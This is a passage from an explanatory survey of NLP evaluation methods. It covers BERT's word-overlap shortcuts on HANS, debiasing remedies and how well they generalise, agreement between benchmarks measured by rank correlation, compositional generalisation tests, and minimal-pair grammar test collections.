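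BERT's failure could have two explanations. BERT might lack the necessary information about syntax, in which case it would have to learn each construction separately. Or it might have the information but not use it, because MNLI has too few examples that require it. If the second explanation is right, a small number of examples of one construction should also improve BERT's handling of others.

Min and colleagues' most successful method swapped subjects and objects. From "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", a program made the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled it "neutral". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's training data, which they counted as 297,000 pairs, and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each amount.

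Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs it rose from 28% to 73% with the largest set. The subject-object swaps in HANS went from 19% to 100%, but those resemble the added examples. The other pairs are a better test of what BERT had learned. These are the average accuracies in per cent, before and after adding 1,215 examples:

| HANS pairs | Not entailed | Entailed | Average of the two |
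|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 → 87.5 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 73.5 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 → 40 |
| All subsequence pairs | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | 52 → 54 |
| All constituent pairs | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | 56 → 57.5 |

The first four rows belong to the lexical overlap category. The added examples did not target prepositional phrases or relative clauses, so the large gains on both are good evidence that BERT already had some usable information about syntax. Randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not produce such gains, so BERT had not just learned to rely less on overlapping words in general.

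The averages also show the method's limits. On passives, accuracy rose slightly on the non-entailed pairs but fell more on the entailed pairs, so the model got worse overall. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training may not have given it a strong enough representation of passives. On subsequence pairs, the rise from 5% to 23% mostly reflects the model's greater tendency to reject entailment.

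### Discounting the easy examples

Another remedy changes how much the model learns from each existing example. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first trained a simple "bias-only" model limited to a known shortcut. For NLI, its inputs were only measures of word overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They then trained the main model to rely less on what this simple model could predict.

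One of their methods multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label during training:

combined probability of a label ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the products must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two labels, the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the bias-only model gives entailment 0.9 because the words overlap. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the combined probability of entailment is 90%. If entailment is the correct label, the main model has little error left to learn from. If entailment is the wrong label, the error is large and the main model changes more. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

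A simpler method weights each example by 1 minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. In the same case, the weight is 0.1 if entailment is correct and 0.9 if it is not. With this method, BERT's overall HANS score rose from 62.4% to 69.2% and its MNLI score fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. The product method raised the HANS score to 67.9%. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs.

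These methods require researchers to know the shortcut in advance. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports that a biased model based on word overlap helped most on HANS, while one given only the hypothesis helped less because it did not capture the overlap shortcut.

Knowledge of the test set can also enter the training this way. Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model for the altered SQuAD paragraphs that looked for sentences sharing words with the question. Their best method raised F1 on these paragraphs from 42.5 to 48.3, and to 51.8 when the bias-only model ignored pronouns and numbers. The sentences added to the paragraphs never repeat a pronoun or number from the question, so this version was closely tailored to the test. They also chose one setting of the method by its results on the test set. F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6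 to 75.9.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a small, weak language model as the biased model, so the shortcut doesn't have to be specified. The weak model got nearly every entailed HANS pair right and nearly every non-entailed pair wrong. Discounting its predictions raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs from 18% to 54%, while accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 99% to 86%. The average of the two rose by 11 points, so the change was more than a shift towards rejecting entailment. Accuracy on MNLI's mismatched half fell from 84.9% to 81.2%.

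*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding shortcut examples during training. It reduces the weight of examples that push the model in a different direction from a set of validation examples. The paper reports greater robustness, but the tests used small artificial datasets in which the researchers had planted the shortcuts. The validation examples all followed the correct rule, so the method still depends on someone supplying data in which the shortcut does not determine the answer.

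### Do the gains reach other datasets?

An improvement on HANS is better evidence of learning if scores on other NLI tests rise too. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tested whether they do, using Clark and colleagues' methods. The table gives scores for BERT with ordinary training, with the product method aimed at word overlap, and with reweighting aimed at sentence length. The last column gives scores for the larger RoBERTa with ordinary training.

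| Test | BERT | Overlap discounted | Length discounted | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 56.9 | 80.0 |
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 80.0 |
| Misleading surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| Word meaning, such as antonyms | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.7 | 92.4 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 88.6 |
| Average of four general datasets | 58.0 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |

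Discounting word overlap raised the HANS score by 7 points but barely changed most other test scores and lowered some. Discounting length lowered the HANS score by about 7 points. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general improvement in inference. RoBERTa, however, scored higher than BERT on every test, as expected if its pre-training had improved its language abilities more broadly.

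Combining the remedies gave inconsistent results. Multiplying the weights for overlap, length and hypothesis-only cues lowered the HANS score to 54.6%. Training a separate model for each cue and combining their predictions raised it to 72.5%, while the average score on the general datasets barely changed, at 58.1.

Correcting one error can also leave the opposite error in place. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) reports that NLI models tend to reject entailment when the two sentences share few words, and that existing methods for reducing word-overlap bias did not correct this. HANS can't detect the problem because its hypotheses always repeat the premise's words.

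*UNMASK* (August 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. A language model proposes patterns in MNLI pairs and writes each one as a short program, such as a check for whether more than half the words match. After statistical tests, another step edits pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the edit lowers a classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern, that is evidence the classifier was using it. BERT used nine of the ten selected patterns, and RoBERTa used six.

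The researchers then used these patterns to build a bias-only model and trained BERT with a version of the product method. These are its accuracies on the non-entailed HANS pairs, with standard deviations over three seeds:

| Heuristic | Ordinary training | Patterns discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 54.3% ± 18.9 |
| Subsequence | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 15.3% ± 2.7 |
| Constituent | 5.3% ± 0.9 | 29.0% ± 1.9 |

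The gain on lexical overlap is 45 points, but its 95% confidence interval extends from about 6 to 84 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. The method probably helped, but three seeds are too few to tell by how much. The smaller gains on the other heuristics are more consistent between runs, though accuracy on those heuristics remained well below chance. The paper reports accuracy above 97% on the entailed pairs, but its other figures imply that accuracy fell from about 99% to 95%.

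The added training showed little benefit outside HANS. BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 80.1% before it and 80.2% after. BERT's inference could still have improved, since SNLI may contain too few misleading pairs for an improvement to show. When the researchers used the NLI models to sort news articles by topic without further training, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 61.0%, but standard deviations of 5 and 8 points make that drop uncertain.

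With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored 80.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, well above BERT's score after the remedy. Discounting the patterns raised RoBERTa's score to 88.4%, but the model still scored only 36.4% on the subsequence pairs.

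## Do datasets built to measure the same ability rank models the same way?

In the debiasing experiment, RoBERTa did better than ordinary BERT on all the NLI tests, but discounting word overlap helped on some of them and not others. With more models and datasets, researchers can measure how similarly two datasets rank the same models by counting the pairs of models that both datasets rank in the same order and the pairs they rank in opposite orders.

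### Counting pairs of models

In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "concurrence" for this kind of agreement. They compared modelling approaches, each a combination of a network architecture and a training procedure. They trained and tested each approach on one benchmark, then trained it afresh and tested it on another. The concurrence of the two benchmarks is the correlation between the two lists of scores.

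Comparing how datasets rank models differs from testing whether a trained model transfers. In Sen and Saffari's experiment, BERT trained on SQuAD did much worse on NewsQA than BERT trained on NewsQA. The two datasets can still have high concurrence if the approaches that do best when trained on SQuAD also do best when trained on NewsQA.

The usual measure of concurrence is Kendall's tau (τ), which compares the order of every pair of models on the two datasets:

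τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Six models form 15 pairs. Kendall's τ is 1 if both datasets put every pair in the same order, (13 − 2) ÷ 15 = 0.73 if they disagree on two pairs, and (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.60 if they disagree on three. For unrelated rankings, τ averages zero, but it can be high by chance when there are few models. Of the 720 possible rankings of six models, 20 reverse at most two pairs relative to a given ranking, so two unrelated datasets would reach 0.73 or more about 3% of the time.

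### Question-answering benchmarks mostly agree

Liu and colleagues compared 32 question-answering benchmarks using 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020. They took τ above 0.8 as a rough guideline for high concurrence. These are the results for six benchmarks with questions written by people:

| | NewsQA | Natural Questions | DROP | HotpotQA | QAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
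| NewsQA | | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | | | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DROP | | | | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | | | | | 0.89 |

The average is 0.84. Researchers had developed many of these approaches on SQuAD, so the result is good evidence that their improvements were not specific to that dataset.

The agreement is weaker evidence about what the benchmarks measure. DROP focuses on numerical reasoning and HotpotQA on combining several facts, while the other four mainly test whether a model can work out who did what to whom. Average concurrence is 0.86 for the six pairs among those four and 0.83 for the nine pairs that involve DROP or HotpotQA. Benchmarks with different focuses agree almost as much as benchmarks with the same focus, so they have convergent validity but little discriminant validity. Liu and colleagues suggest that nearly all of them require a model to work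 out who did what to whom, or that improving at this goes along with improving at the other skills.

Part of the agreement also comes from the large gap between approaches that used pre-trained language models and those that did not. On SQuAD, each of the ten pre-trained approaches outscored each of the other ten, and these comparisons make up 100 of the 190 pairs. A benchmark that also ranked every pre-trained approach above the others, but ordered the approaches within each group at random, would have an expected τ of 100 ÷ 190 = 0.53 with SQuAD.

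In the published scores, SQuAD and NewsQA rank 12 pairs of approaches in opposite orders. In each of these pairs, either both approaches are pre-trained or neither is. The τ between the two rankings is 0.87 overall, 0.78 among the pre-trained approaches and 0.69 among the others. The benchmarks therefore agree on more than the benefit of pre-training, but they agree less within each group than overall.

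### Agreement without any reading

Liu and colleagues also looked for the simplest benchmark that would rank approaches as SQuAD does. They made each passage by drawing 150 words at random from a vocabulary of 68,429. For each question, they picked one word of the passage as the answer and copied up to ten words around it, leaving a blank for the answer. They then replaced words in the copy with related ones, shuffled the copy slightly and dropped some words. The passages have no meaning to understand, so a model has to find the answer by matching the altered copy to the right place in the passage.

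According to the published scores for the ten approaches without pre-training, this benchmark ranks 5 of the 45 pairs of approaches in the opposite order from SQuAD. NewsQA, which has real questions about real news stories, reverses 7. A model that is good at loose word matching can do well on both SQuAD and the random words, so SQuAD's ranking of these approaches may largely reflect that skill.

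The agreement did not hold for the pre-trained approaches. Four of the five that did best on SQuAD scored below 1% on the random words. Using real Wikipedia passages with the same kind of question did not restore the agreement. Liu and colleagues then found high concurrence with SQuAD, for both pre-trained and other approaches, using a benchmark whose passages were database facts, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", rather than natural sentences. Some of its questions required a model to know that two phrases name the same thing or that NASA is a space agency.

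A benchmark can also have low concurrence because different approaches get nearly the same score on it. On the simplest task of bAbI, a set of artificial stories about people moving between rooms, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%.

Conversely, rankings can agree even when scores differ greatly. When Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 examples to 1,000, an approach called BiDAF fell from 67% to 8%. The new ranking of all 20 approaches still correlated with the original ranking (τ = 0.77).

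### The choice of models changes the result

Since pre-training alone settled the order of more than half of the pairs, a different selection of approaches could have produced a different τ. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect using published results from more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 language models. Agreement between two tests of chat models, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models compared. With very small sets of models, the standard deviation of τ across random selections approached 0.25.

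Agreement between benchmarks depends on how widely the models vary in quality, as well as on how many are compared. Perlitz and colleagues compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as those in third to seventh place. Agreement was lower among neighbours, especially in small sets, because models with similar scores are more likely to change order. Two benchmarks can thus both rank large models above small ones but order the best models differently. Someone choosing between leading models needs to know how well the benchmarks agree on those models, which a figure for the whole range does not show.

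There is also no standard for what counts as high. Perlitz and colleagues found earlier studies that used a threshold of 0.8 and others that used 0.7, sometimes with different kinds of correlation. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their order, tends to be higher than τ. Across their benchmark pairs the relation was roughly

Pearson's correlation = 0.86 × τ + 0.21,

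so a τ of 0.70 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore much easier to pass with Pearson's correlation.

They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of quality, and separately reporting agreement among closely ranked models. They also recommend comparing a new benchmark with the combined ranking from several established ones. In their tests, following these recommendations together reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

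Their proposed threshold is more questionable. A benchmark counts as agreeing if its correlation with the combined ranking is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This adjusts for the choice of models, but a benchmark can pass with a weak correlation if the others also agree only weakly.

### Tests of compositional generalisation

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who learns the word "hedgehog" from "The hedgehog saw the cat" can also understand "The cat saw the hedgehog". *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests this by having a model translate English sentences into logical formulas. Its generalisation set puts words in grammatical roles they never had in the training set. In another dataset, SCAN, a model must translate commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into the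 actions jump, jump, turn left. In one version, the training commands include "jump" only on its own, and the test uses it in longer commands.

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) asked whether such tests agree. They used two datasets generated by rule-based programs, COGS and SCAN, and two written by people, GeoQuery and Spider. In the last two, a model must turn a question into a formal query. GeoQuery's questions are about geography, and Spider's are about many kinds of database.

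Sun and colleagues used 18 splits of the four datasets, where a split is a way of dividing a dataset into training and test items. Four were random, and the rest tested different ideas of compositional generalisation. Length splits put short items in the training set and long ones in the test set. Template splits test models on query patterns that are absent from training. Others keep the parts similar in training and test but make their combinations as different as possible.

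They trained six approaches on each split, with three to five seeds. T5 and BART were pre-trained language models. Two LSTMs and a Transformer started from random weights, as did Neural-BTG, a system designed for compositional tasks. These are the accuracies in per cent on two of the length splits:

| Approach | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 41.1 | 35.4 |
| BART | 36.1 | 7.4 |
| Transformer | 22.0 | 17.5 |
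| Neural-BTG | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| One-directional LSTM | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| Two-directional LSTM | 16.2 | 14.0 |

Nine pairs are in the same order on both datasets, five are reversed and one is tied on Spider, so τ is (9 − 5) ÷ 15 = 0.27. The published figure is 0.23, presumably because it accounts for differences between seeds. With only six approaches, one unusual result can determine whether two datasets appear to agree. BART is involved in four of the five reversals, and without it τ would be 0.70. BART also came last on Spider's random split, so its low score may have little to do with length.

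Over all 153 pairs of splits, the average concurrence was 0.22, which corresponds to about six reversed pairs out of 15. Reruns of the same split with different seeds averaged 0.76, or about two reversed pairs, so seeds explain only a small part of the disagreement. Because even reruns fell short of 0.8, Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold for high concurrence to 0.7. Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached it, and about four would be expected to do so by chance if the rankings of the six approaches were unrelated.

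Some of those ten agreements are poor evidence that the tests measure compositional generalisation. GeoQuery's random split had a concurrence of 0.84 with Spider's template split, although only the template split was designed to test compositional generalisation. SCAN's template split had a concurrence of 0.76 with Spider's random split, and all six approaches ranked in the same order on both by average score. But five of the six scored between 0.0% and 1.1% on the SCAN split, so most of that order depends on tiny differences.

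Two of SCAN's other splits, one based on length and one on new combinations, ranked approaches in largely the same order, with a concurrence of 0.72. But the best score on either split was 15.3%, so none of the approaches had learned what the splits were testing.

### Why do the compositional tests disagree?

Sun and colleagues first compared human-written datasets with ones generated by rules. Average concurrence was 0.54 among splits of the human-written datasets, 0.22 among the artificial splits, and 0.19 between the two kinds. This comparison does not isolate the effect of human authorship, because the human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, also share the task of turning questions into queries, while the artificial ones, COGS and SCAN, differ in their tasks as well as their sentences.

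Another possibility was that the splits test different abilities under one name. If so, splits that define the ability the same way should agree even when their data differ. Their average concurrence was 0.32, compared with 0.38 for splits of the same dataset that define the ability differently, so sharing a data source mattered slightly more than sharing a definition. Agreement was lowest when both the data and the definition differed.

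Sun and colleagues made a length split for COGS so they could compare all four datasets under this one definition. Even then, the datasets did not rank models consistently, with concurrences ranging from −0.09 to 0.54 and averaging only 0.16.

A single dataset can also mix very different tasks. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts examine one COGS task on which models generally succeed and another on which no current model makes progress. They argue that the gap reflects deep properties of the tasks. An overall COGS score combines results from such different tasks, so two approaches can earn similar scores in different ways.

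### Replacing familiar words with made-up ones

Pre-trained models may have already seen the supposedly new combinations. The COGS training set can exclude sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, but T5's pre-training text almost certainly contains sentences in which someone sees or likes a hedgehog. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) called this problem uncontrolled lexical exposure. Even exposure limited to the allowed roles helped in *COGS*, where showing each restricted word 100 times instead of once significantly improved how well all three tested models used it in new roles.

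Kim and colleagues replaced the restricted words in both the sentences and the formulas with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pre-training text. They then fine-tuned T5 again, and its accuracy on the generalisation set fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%.

Lost exposure to the combinations may not fully explain the drop. Accuracy fell from 96% to between 74% and 80% on words in new roles, but it fell just as far, from 97% to between 70% and 78%, when the made-up words kept the role they had in training. T5 evidently had trouble with the strings themselves, even when it didn't need to form a new combination.

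Sun and colleagues extended the test to GeoQuery and SCAN. The pre-trained models again did much worse on the altered versions, while the others did not, so the rankings changed. Concurrence between the original and altered versions was 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery, about 0.60 for COGS and below 0.30 for SCAN. None reached the threshold of 0.7, although the versions differed only in their words.

Controlling exposure did little to make different tests agree. Average concurrence among the affected splits fell from 0.49 to 0.41, but rose from 0.63 to 0.66 when SCAN is left out. Their average concurrence with unaltered splits rose from 0.25 to 0.26. With only six approaches, such small gains are weak evidence of an improvement.

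### Benchmarks for current language models

These experiments used older approaches, and researchers no longer train most language models separately for each benchmark. Desai and colleagues gave 53 models from 31 families instructions but no examples, and tested them on 17 benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because the models' scores differed too little or formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

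They measured agreement using Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' positions in two rankings. Its values are usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same data, so they are not directly comparable with the tau values above. Capability benchmarks assigned to the same concept agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Many correlations between benchmarks for refusal, for safety detection and for bias were close to zero or negative.

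Capability benchmarks for different concepts agreed about as strongly as those for the same concept, except for summarisation. Desai and colleagues checked this using the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two statistical models predicted answers left out of the fitting, using a measure that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guesses.

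Allowing separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, so it helped no more across the two concepts than within reasoning. The largest improvement, 0.062, came from pairing refusal benchmarks, which reward models for declining harmful requests, with over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise them for declining harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so these benchmarks measure different things.

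The lack of separation between reasoning and knowledge does not prove that they are one ability, because it could also result from the general advantage of larger models that Kearns described. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove the effect of general ability, but their findings held when they repeated it separately for models released before and after October 2024.

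Individual benchmarks can also measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong, given only that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

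### Shared format

Two benchmarks can also agree because they score answers the same way. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a label exactly, or free answers judged by another language model. They then used a regression to estimate how much a shared format and a shared concept each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks.

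The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the only format distinction was whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and was slightly negative for concept. For example, SGBench's multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like free-answer tests of refusal.

Similarly, gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks.

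Changing the format can also reverse a ranking. Diddee and colleagues compared eight models on a multiple-choice quiz about Hindu mythology and on items about Hinduism from HellaSwag, where the task is to identify the right continuation of a text. Some of the best models on the quiz ranked near the bottom on the HellaSwag items. Because there were few HellaSwag items, the researchers also measured how well equally small samples of the quiz reproduced the full quiz's ranking.

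### General ability and unwillingness in tests of persuasion

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, estimated how much agreement remains after removing the effect of general ability. They ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable rankings, the average Spearman correlation was 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for measurement error.

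They measured general ability with two standard benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. If two tests have a correlation of *r*, and correlations of *a* and *b* with general ability, the correlation that remains is

(*r* − *a* × *b*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²)).

In one test, the model tries to change another language model's view on a debatable claim. In another, it tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. The two tests' rankings had a correlation of 0.56, and their correlations with general ability were 0.90 and 0.63. General ability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.57 (0.90 × 0.63), so the two tests agreed almost entirely because generally capable models did well on both. Across all eight tests, removing general ability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

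The agreement also depended on the range of models, as Perlitz and colleagues would predict. It averaged 0.35 among the ten models, including the weakest, that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on their own computers. Among the five frontier models it was 0.00, though five models are too few for a precise estimate.

Some of the disagreement came from models that declined the task. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero in their main analysis, and excluding them raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Less direct refusals had a large effect on one test, which asks a model to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, the test's average correlation with the others rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The original ranking had mostly reflected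 how often models declined to support the false claim, and the models that declined most often appeared to be the most persuasive when they did try.

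## Do tests of grammar agree about what language models know?

In most tests of grammar, researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences in a minimal pair. The model is right if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can't refuse, as it can when asked for a persuasive paragraph.

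Several collections of minimal pairs cover the same phenomena with different words and sentence patterns. They have sometimes led to opposite conclusions about which models know more grammar.

### From word probabilities to a score

A model that predicts the next word gives a probability to each word of a sentence in turn. The probability of the sentence is the product:

P(The cats annoy Tim) = P(The) × P(cats | The) × P(annoy | The cats) × P(Tim | The cats annoy)

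The vertical bar means "given the words so far". The model gets the pair right if this product is larger than the one for "The cats annoys Tim". BERT fills in blanks, so researchers usually hide the verb and compare the probabilities BERT gives the two forms in its place.

No fine-tuning is necessary, which avoids a problem that affects NLI. A model fine-tuned on sentences labelled "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" may learn the distinction from the labels. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) point out in *BLiMP* that the model's score then doesn't separate what it already knew from what the fine-tuning taught it.

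The score can still depend on words that have nothing to do with the phenomenon. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "The cats" a model assigns a probability of 0.06 to "is" and 0.04 to "are", so the wrong verb is more probable. Suppose also that it assigns "numerous" a probability of 0.0001 after "is" and 0.001 after "are". Then "is numerous" has a probability of 0.000006 and "are numerous" has a probability of 0.00004, so the model gets the pair right when whole sentences are compared. Some researchers therefore compare probabilities only at the critical word (here, the verb). Warstadt and colleagues found that both methods gave broadly similar results overall, but Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences.

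### Four collections of minimal pairs

BLiMP has become the standard collection for English. A program generated its sentence pairs by filling templates written by linguists with words from a vocabulary annotated with grammatical and semantic features. To check the pairs, 20 people chose the better sentence in five pairs from each set. The majority choice matched BLiMP's label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time.

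Huebner and colleagues created Zorro in 2021 to test models trained on speech to children, who rarely hear many of BLiMP's words. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLAMS, which covers one phenomenon in English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian. SyntaxGym uses sentences designed by hand.

| Collection | Phenomena | Size | Words |
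|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 12 in English | 67 sets of 1,000 pairs | Over 3,000 |
| Zorro | 13 in English | 23 sets | Typical of speech to children |
| CLAMS | Subject-verb agreement | Seven constructions in five languages | Mostly translated from an English test with under 200 |
| SyntaxGym | Several in English | 1,018 pairs suited to whole-sentence scoring | Chosen to avoid implausible sentences |

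BLiMP's templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". This should matter little, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

Testing whether a model has learned a phenomenon takes more than one set of sentence pairs. In BLiMP, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical because "what" stands for the missing object of "find", and the same sentence with "that" is ungrammatical. When the object is present, as in "many waiters find keys", "that" is right and "what" is wrong. Warstadt and colleagues found that all their models mostly succeeded when "that" was right and failed when "what" was right. A model that always prefers "that" after "knew" would produce this pattern, so the good scores are no evidence that the models connected "what" to the missing object.

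Subject-verb agreement results on CLAMS also call for caution. Mueller and colleagues' English LSTMs scored 100% on simple sentences such as "The author laughs", but 63% when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb and 55% on sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims".

### Does speech to children teach models more grammar?

Some researchers had reported that models learn grammar better from transcripts of adults talking to children than from the same amount of ordinary text. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, tested this claim on several collections. They trained small models from scratch, either on such transcripts or on an equal amount of Wikipedia, which came to about 4.3 million words for English. One type of model predicted the next word, like GPT-2, and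 the other filled in blanks, like RoBERTa. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

| Model and training text | BLiMP | Zorro | CLAMS, English | CLAMS, French | CLAMS, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, speech to children | 61 | 76 | 60 | 64 | 69 |
| Next word, Wikipedia | 61 | 69 | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| Blanks, speech to children | 59 | 66 | 57 | 59 | 70 |
| Blanks, Wikipedia | 59 | 67 | 63 | 69 | 75 |

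The next-word models score the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on speech to children or on Wikipedia. Training on speech to children gives higher scores on Zorro, while training on Wikipedia gives higher scores on CLAMS. A researcher who used only one of these test sets could have reached any of the three conclusions. The Zorro result is the least certain because the scores varied by about 4 points either way.

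The datasets disagree partly because they test different mixes of phenomena. About 40% of the English utterances to children are questions, and the models trained on them did particularly well on constructions that involve questions. CLAMS tests only subject-verb agreement, so this advantage can't appear there.

The choice of words could also favour one kind of training text. CLAMS uses the noun "author", which occurs 673 times in the English Wikipedia sample and twice in the speech to children. Its verb "laughs" occurs 14 times in the Wikipedia sample and 143 times in the speech to children. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new test, FIT-CLAMS, using only words that appear in both training texts. They sorted nouns and verbs into ten frequency bands and picked one of each from every band, once using the frequencies in speech to children and once using those in Wikipedia.

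They also kept the verb the same within each pair and changed the subject, as in "the farmer arrives" and "the farmers arrives". The model is right if it gives "arrives" a higher probability after the singular subject. The next-word models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Training text | Words chosen by frequency in | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | Speech to children | 63 | 78 | 73 |
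| Speech to children | Wikipedia | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Wikipedia | Speech to children | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75 | 88 | 82 |

The Wikipedia models score higher in every comparison, so familiarity with the test words does not explain their advantage in agreement. The choice of words still affects the size of the gap. In French, it is 8 points on words from speech to children and 21 points on words from Wikipedia.

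Scores on FIT-CLAMS were also generally higher than on CLAMS. Padovani and colleagues attribute this to removing words the models had never seen, but they also changed the scoring, which may have contributed. FIT-CLAMS doesn't test questions, so it can't explain the Zorro result. The results support two narrow claims better than one broad one: training on Wikipedia helped more with agreement, and training on speech to children may help with questions.

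### Comparing scores from different papers

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, compared published scores of models trained on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. They concluded that training on speech to children has no consistent effect on scores, partly because GPT-2 models did equally well on BLiMP whether they were trained on such speech or on other text.

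The results were different on PoSH-Bench, a collection of 4,500 pairs. It covers constructions, such as yes/no questions, that linguists cite when they argue that children could not learn grammar from what they hear alone. GPT-2 models trained on a corpus of mostly transcribed speech scored 65%, 64% and 69% with 10, 30 and 50 million words. Those trained on Wikipedia scored 49%, 58% and 57%. Bazin and colleagues also give scores of 61% on Zorro for both of Padovani and colleagues' training texts, but the original paper reports 76% and 69%. The correct figures make it more likely that the effect depends on the test.

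Two further tests concern questions with two gaps. One contrasts "Which article did you file without reading?" with the ungrammatical "Which article did you file the report without reading?" The other contrasts "Which article did you file and read?" with the ungrammatical "Which article did you file and read the report?" A Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, was trained on speech to children and scored 31% on the first test and 69% on the second. An LSTM trained on the same data scored 49% and 21%. Which network looks better therefore depends on the test, although neither showed reliable knowledge of such questions.

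Another weakness of comparisons across papers is that the models usually differ in several ways at once. Bazin and colleagues observe that fill-in-the-blank models outperform next-word models on grammar tests, but the best fill-in-the-blank models in their comparison also had improvements to their design or training. When Padovani and colleagues trained both types on the same text, the next-word models usually did better.

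### When all the tests agree

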